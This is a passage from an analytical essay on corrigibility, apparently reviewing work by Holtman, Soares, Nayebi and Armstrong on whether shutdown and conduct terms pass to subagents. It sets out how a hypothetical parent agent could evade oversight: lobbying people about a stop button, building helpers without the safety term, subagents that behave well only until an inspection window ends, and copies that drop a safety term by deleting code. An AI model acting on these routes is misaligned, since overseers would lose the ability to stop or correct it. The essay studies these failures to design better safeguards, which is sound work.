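Holtman's car factory agent has a similar correction, which is why it was indifferent to whether its second production line could be stopped. Besides adding a penalty, he tried multiplying the correction by 0.9, so that it refunded only part of the agent's loss. The agent then built the line with a stop function, but it also spent two steps lobbying for a later button press. The unrefunded part of the loss gave it a reason both to make its subagent stoppable and to influence people.

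### Paying for inheritance

Designers could penalize the parent for building anything that lacks the term. In the forbidden-square world, suppose the parent loses c when it switches on a helper without the term at step 4. The plan's value is then 0.599 − 0.815c, so the parent prefers the long route when c is above about 0.30.

Soares and colleagues consider penalizing an agent for building other agents without shutdown buttons, as well as for deception and manipulation, but find this approach unsatisfactory. The agent still wants what the penalty forbids, so it has a reason to look for a method that the designers' definition doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. In the forbidden-square world, a parent that found such a method would get the full 0.599, whatever the value of c. Soares and colleagues also think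 it unwise to run a program that searches for ways to harm its makers, even if the makers expect the search to fail.

The designers would also have to decide how much the parent should give up to make sure its helpers carry the term. Soares and colleagues see a tension between passing on shutdown behaviour and pursuing the normal goal. An agent that put passing it on above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Holtman gives a similar warning about his penalty of 10,000 for changes to the agent's reward function. If the penalty is too high, the agent may build elaborate defences against giant meteorites, and an attacker can extort cars from it with a threat that isn't very credible. A parent with an enormous penalty for any helper that lost the term would be open to the same kind of threat from anyone able to tamper with a helper.

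### Nayebi's five rewards

Nayebi makes inheritance part of a formal design. The agent has the four safety rewards described earlier, for deference (U₁), a working off-switch (U₂), truthfulness (U₃) and low impact (U₄), and a fifth, U₅, for its task. The task reward always lies between −B and B. The agent maximizes

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where each weight is smaller than the one before it. The weights must also satisfy

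α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

where |c| is the smallest impact penalty, other than zero, that can occur. For example, if B is 1 and the impact penalty is always 0 or 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 will do. An agent that acts without waiting for approval loses 14 points, because its deference reward falls from +1 to −1. The most it could gain in return is 8 points from truthfulness, 3 from low impact and 2 from the task, or 13 in total. So it waits.

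Subagents appear when Nayebi extends the model to many rounds. Among the agent's actions is one called *spawn*, which starts a new process from a given program, set of model weights or prompt. The model's state then includes a description of every active subagent. Nayebi counts an agent as corrigible over many rounds if it meets four conditions:

- C1: it shuts down when either it or the person chooses shutdown.
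- C2: it doesn't interfere with the off-switch or make a gradual loss of human control more likely.
- C3: every subagent it spawns satisfies C1, C2 and C3 in all later rounds.
- C4: within those limits, it pursues its task.

Because C3 refers to itself, it covers subagents of subagents too. In the forbidden-square world, a rule of this form would stop the parent from using a second or third helper to get around the term.

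Nayebi doesn't prove that an agent would choose to build only corrigible subagents. In the theorem for many rounds, Theorem 3, he defines the spawn action so that every subagent inherits the five rewards. The theorem itself is about errors. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned reward in any round, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. The chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a forbidden impact at any point in T rounds is at most

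(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

where C is a number that depends on the weights and the discount factor. If there are no errors, the chance is zero. All three failures are things the agent itself does, so the bound says nothing directly about what its subagents do.

The theorem also assumes that the agent cares very little about the future. The margin by which each safety reward outweighs the others must exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds, which Nayebi bounds by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward possible in one round, where γ is the discount factor. With the weights above, the smallest margin is 1 and the largest reward is 20, so γ has to be below about 0.024. If γ is 0.02, a reward one round later counts for a fiftieth as much. The last bracket in the bound then comes to about 6.4 million after five rounds, so the bound is useful only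 if the errors are tiny.

Choosing different weights doesn't help much. The margin for low impact is never more than α₄, while the largest reward is always more than 4α₄, because the three weights before α₄ are all larger. The assumption therefore fails for every discount factor of 1/9 or more. Nayebi gives a limit of up to 1/3, but he raises the weights one at a time to get it, and they also have to stay in order. For higher discount factors he suggests clipping the rewards, which would reduce how much later rounds can matter. The forbidden-square world has a discount factor of 0.95, so without clipping the theorem doesn't cover a parent that plans that far ahead.

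The theorem's other two bounds are also weak. One concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0, for full human control, to 1, for none. If no failure occurs, the chance that the meter passes 0.9 within five rounds is at most 92%, and this limit rises toward 100% with each further round. The other bound guarantees that people benefit overall, but it is informative only if the expected task reward in every round is at least B, which is also the maximum.

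### Inspecting the finished agent

Designers could inspect the finished helper instead of controlling how the parent builds it. Nayebi considers this kind of inspection for cases where an attacker has overwritten an agent's rewards, and proves that no program can do it for every possible agent.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose an inspector could always tell whether an agent would ever misbehave. For any program P, we could build an agent that runs P, does nothing else until P stops, and then misbehaves. The inspector could then determine whether P stops by checking whether this agent would ever misbehave, which contradicts Turing's result.

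Designers could still check particular agents, approve a few well-understood designs, and forbid the parent to build anything else. Nayebi lists restricting the class of agents as one way around the result, but thinks people are unlikely to do it. The restriction may be more practical for a parent under a reward lock, because the designers only have to limit what one agent builds.

Another way around it is to check a limited number of steps. An inspector can run the agent in a simulation many times, stop each run after H steps and count the runs in which it misbehaves. Nayebi shows that this takes a manageable amount of time. But the test in his proof passes an agent if its estimated chance of misbehaving is below 1/4. So an agent that misbehaved in a tenth of runs would normally pass, even though he defines a safe agent as one that never misbehaves within H steps.

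A subagent can also wait until the inspected period is over, like Armstrong's program that does nothing for two turns and can then do anything. But the delay can make the subagent not worth building. In the forbidden-square world, a subagent that behaves well for its first H steps can walk up to the square, wait there and cross on the next step. It reaches the button H + 8 steps after the parent started building it. If H is more than 12, this is slower than the long route, and the parent has no reason to build the subagent. So a limited inspection can be enough if delay would make the forbidden plan worthless. It offers less protection against a patient parent, or against a subagent whose work is worth a long wait.

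### Robots and boulders

An inheritance requirement applies only to things the designers recognize as agents. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong points out that the parent agent could get past the red button with a brainless subagent that just goes straight ahead, or even with a boulder rolling down the corridor.

To include a subagent's abilities in the penalty, designers would have to ask what would happen if the subagent went to the red button instead. That question makes no sense for a boulder, whose momentum determines where it goes. Armstrong asks how a robot with a fixed program is any different, since its program determines where it goes.

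A boulder also has no reward, so it can't inherit a locked term. If the button in the forbidden-square world responded to any heavy object, the parent could roll a boulder across the square without breaking a rule about agents. The designers could treat the push as the parent's own conduct, much as people hold someone responsible for throwing a stone. They could treat launching a robot with a fixed program the same way.

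This suggests penalizing the parent for the foreseeable effects of anything whose path it has fixed in advance, and requiring anything that chooses its own path to carry the term. But many cases would fall in between, such as a robot that follows a fixed route but steers around obstacles. And people choose their own paths but can't carry a locked term. As with the boy who breaks a vase, it would be hard to write a precise rule for such cases.

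### Building without the spawn action

Nayebi avoids the problem of definition by making subagent creation a separate action, *spawn*. Armstrong's grid world has no such action, and the parent assembles its subagent through ordinary movements. Nayebi's examples of actions include *move* and *write*, and an agent might use those two to write a program where another machine will run it. It would then have built a subagent without using *spawn*, so C3, which covers only spawned subagents, wouldn't apply.

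Holtman's model has no special action for building subagents. It treats people, the weather, falling apples and subagents as physical processes that affect what happens next. His agent can therefore foresee the effects of a subagent however it was assembled. But the model gives designers no way to pick out the subagents that should have a stop function, and Holtman relies instead on advanced agents wanting to keep control of what they build. An agent with that motive would want its courier to obey its orders, but might not care whether the courier breaks things.

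Nayebi's deference reward gives some protection against unlabelled building, because the agent has to wait for approval before every action. A person could refuse to let it assemble a robot. But each step, such as picking up a motor or saving a file, may look harmless, and the truthfulness reward doesn't require the agent to explain what the steps are for.

Nayebi expects the low-impact reward to block statements that are true but misleading. In the 2026 version of his paper, this reward uses a stepwise inaction baseline, so an idle parent isn't penalized for what its subagent does. Nayebi also suggests an auxiliary value that is 1 as long as the agent's own five rewards and their weights stay the same. This would discourage the agent from changing its rewards or getting someone else to change them. But like a reward lock, it wouldn't be triggered if the agent built a separate machine with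 different rewards.

### Doing without a definition

Designers might settle for a weaker rule that allows the parent any number of subagents as long as none has much influence. A thermostat would then need no locked term, whether or not it counts as an agent. But the designers would need a way to measure influence, which is the problem impact penalties were supposed to solve.

Holtman suggests that if agents usually build subagents from parts they buy, society could make sure that parts with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest. The same could apply to parts with a built-in conduct term. In the forbidden-square world, if the parts for an unrestricted helper were hard enough to get that building it took more than 14 steps, the parent would walk instead of building it, and nobody would need to be able to recognize such a helper.

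Software is harder to control in this way. An agent can copy itself as easily as any other file, and a full copy has the same locked term. If the term's effects are spread throughout a trained model, removing them without damaging the model's abilities would probably require more training. That would take time, people might notice it, and the original agent would have to ensure that the new one learned what it wanted. But if the term is a separate piece of code, the original agent can leave it out of a copy by deleting a few lines.

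The parent may not need a copy, because a program that walks a robot down the short route could be very short, and an agent able to rewrite its own code could easily write one from scratch. The restriction would then have to be in the robot's body, for example in motors that stop at the edge of the forbidden square whatever program is running.
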